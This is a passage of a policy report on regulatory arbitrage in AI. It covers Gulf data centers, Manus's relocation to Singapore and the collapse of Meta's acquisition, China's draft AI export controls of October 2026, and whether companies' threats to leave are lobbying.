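OpenAI came closest to a threat over a different matter, its plan to change its corporate structure. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan. OpenAI denied having any plans to move. The state's attorney general accepted a revised plan in October, and Altman wrote that he had assured the attorney general the company would not threaten to leave. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but he blamed a state law about gender identity in schools.

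Critics of Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination also blamed it for driving business away, and Musk's AI company xAI sued the state. According to PYMNTS, Governor Jared Polis answered that "far more" companies were moving to Colorado than leaving. His claim covers all kinds of companies, so it is weak evidence about the effect of an AI law.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviews legislation up to June 2026, finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. Developers have therefore had little reason to leave, and the record so far doesn't prove that they would tolerate much stricter rules.

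### Why companies build in the Gulf

American companies have nevertheless announced large data centers abroad, most visibly in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster on the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft has said it will spend more than $15 billion in the United Arab Emirates between 2023 and 2029.

Power is one reason to build abroad, because a new data center can wait years for a grid connection in parts of the United States. Another is the Gulf states' money. In a July 2025 message to staff, reported by Wired, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest and that it was hard to stay at the frontier without it. He wanted the investment but objected to building large training clusters there, so a company can accept Gulf money without moving its computers. Customers are a third reason, especially for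 cloud companies. Microsoft says it uses its chips in the Emirates to offer models from several developers, and many governments want their data kept in their own countries.

There is little sign that companies went to Abu Dhabi to escape AI safety laws. The chips came with American security and reporting conditions that a data center in Texas would not have faced. Avoiding slow permitting is a more plausible motive. If a company can build a power plant in Abu Dhabi in half the time it would take in Virginia, it does escape domestic rules, though they concern construction and the environment. Companies rarely publish the calculations behind these decisions, and their public statements tend to mention customers and partnership more than permits.

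The amounts are still small compared with American capacity. The 35,000 GB300 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025 have about as much computing power as 130,000 H100s, or roughly 12 percent of the computing power at the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. According to Redwood, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centers in the United States.

### Manus and the move to Singapore

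The best-known company to move its headquarters is Manus, a Chinese company that makes an AI agent for tasks such as analyzing stocks. It began in Beijing and became famous in March 2025. A month later its parent company raised $75 million in a round led by the Californian investor Benchmark. The US Treasury began investigating whether the deal had broken American restrictions on investment in sensitive Chinese technology, according to Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta’s US$2 bil acquisition of AI firm Manus*. In July Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs.

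Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that Manus may have moved to Singapore because a Singaporean company could take American money more easily and might be able to get advanced Nvidia chips. If so, Manus was mainly trying to escape American rules about Chinese companies, not Chinese rules about AI. TikTok and the clothing company Shein had tried to distance themselves from China in the same way, but Gordon notes that TikTok still faced an American ban and Shein never got its New York listing.

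Moving abroad seemed to work for Manus at first. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy the company for about $2 billion and close Manus's remaining operations in China. The Chinese government then began a review. In March 2026 officials summoned the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On April 27 China's state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal, although Manus's employees had already joined Meta and its investors had been paid.

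In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus's early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back from Meta for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By September, it was operating independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

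Singapore's national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China had broken no local laws by blocking Meta's deal with Manus, and that a company's home government decides whether it may relocate, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Beijing's power over Manus came largely from people and investors it could still reach. Founders would be harder to stop if they started abroad and kept no staff or family in China, and Gordon expects more of them to do this.

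### China's draft controls of October 2026

After the Manus deal, Chinese officials tried to stop other companies from doing the same. Bloomberg reported that they told Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American investment unless the government approved it, and decided on similar limits for ByteDance. New rules on outbound investment took effect on July 1, 2026. They extend technology export controls to transfers made as part of an investment abroad, according to *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. A founder who sets up a foreign subsidiary and gives it the company's technology may therefore need an export license.

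On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and restrict exports of models of any size trained on less sensitive "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover agents that serve defense, core government work or key information infrastructure.

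China's draft controls would apply if DeepSeek installed a model containing restricted technology on a server in Frankfurt, but not if it answered a user in Berlin by running the same model on a server in Hangzhou. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as a distinction between offering access to a model and transferring or deploying the technology behind it. In June the US Commerce Department had treated even a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as something it could license. The Chinese approach is easier to enforce because a developer knows where it has put its model's weights but often doesn't know who its users are.

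The draft leaves most AI technology free to export and does not cover anything developers have already published. It also promises simpler licensing for open-source releases and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad. While officials finish the rules, companies must register certain transfers in advance. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration. Public comment closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December.

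These controls would give a Chinese developer a reason to keep its best models at home and sell access over the internet. The American rule of November 2026 adds another reason, since a developer that wants to run a restricted model on a large cluster in Malaysia could now need permission from both Beijing and Washington. Selling access this way would change if China also restricted use of the service. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had met with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance and discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

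### A serious risk or a bargaining tool?

Offshoring is most worrying under rules that no government has yet adopted. Suppose the United States banned training runs above a certain size, or made developers wait a year for approval. A company that obeyed could lose its position in the industry, so paying 10 percent more for a foreign data center would seem worthwhile. A wealthy country with spare electricity might welcome the run. Laws that cover only models offered in a particular market, such as Europe or California, might not help, because the company could keep the finished model for its own research. Other governments may encourage such moves. Lancieri's *AI regulation* criticizes policy debates for overlooking how countries and companies use AI rules strategically.

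*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the same incentive within Europe. The act requires member states to set up sandboxes, programs in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Drawing on research into financial regulation, the paper predicts that some developers will choose the country whose sandbox seems least strict.

Chinese developers have already shown that training can move. When American controls kept the best chips out of China, they rented clusters abroad. They were avoiding a foreign government's rule, but developers escaping a domestic rule would have the same incentive if they could gain a large advantage by moving somewhere the rule didn't apply.

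People who regard the threat to leave as mostly lobbying can point out that companies tend to warn of an exodus while legislators are still debating a bill, and then comply once it passes. Companies usually have easier options than leaving, such as getting a bill narrowed, as happened with SB 53, or challenging a law in court, as xAI did in Colorado. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how the software company Workday proposed that rules should cover AI only when it is the "controlling" factor in an important decision, which could exempt its own recruiting software.

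*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes OpenAI for warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would send AI development to countries with little oversight. It responds that China, the rival companies mention most often, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release. The AI Now Institute, which favors stricter regulation, says that those who have used the idea of an arms race with China to resist rules have mostly had industry motives. Those motives are a reason for suspicion, but a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that makes it. Redwood's argument does more to weaken the threat to move abroad, because a company that the government would not allow to leave has little to bargain with.

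To show that a company moved abroad to escape a rule, one would need to know whether it moved after a costly rule took effect, whether the move freed it from that rule, and whether cheaper power or new investors would have drawn it abroad anyway. Withheld products and new offices are not enough evidence. The existing cases suggest that developers move training when a rule depends on location and costs them a great deal. The AI laws passed so far in Europe and the United States seem to depend too little on location, and cost developers too little, to cause such moves.

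BIS's February 2027 deadline for existing data centers will be another test. If Chinese developers that lose their foreign clusters move their training to the United States, which the November rule does not cover, that will be further evidence that developers go where the rules let them get chips.
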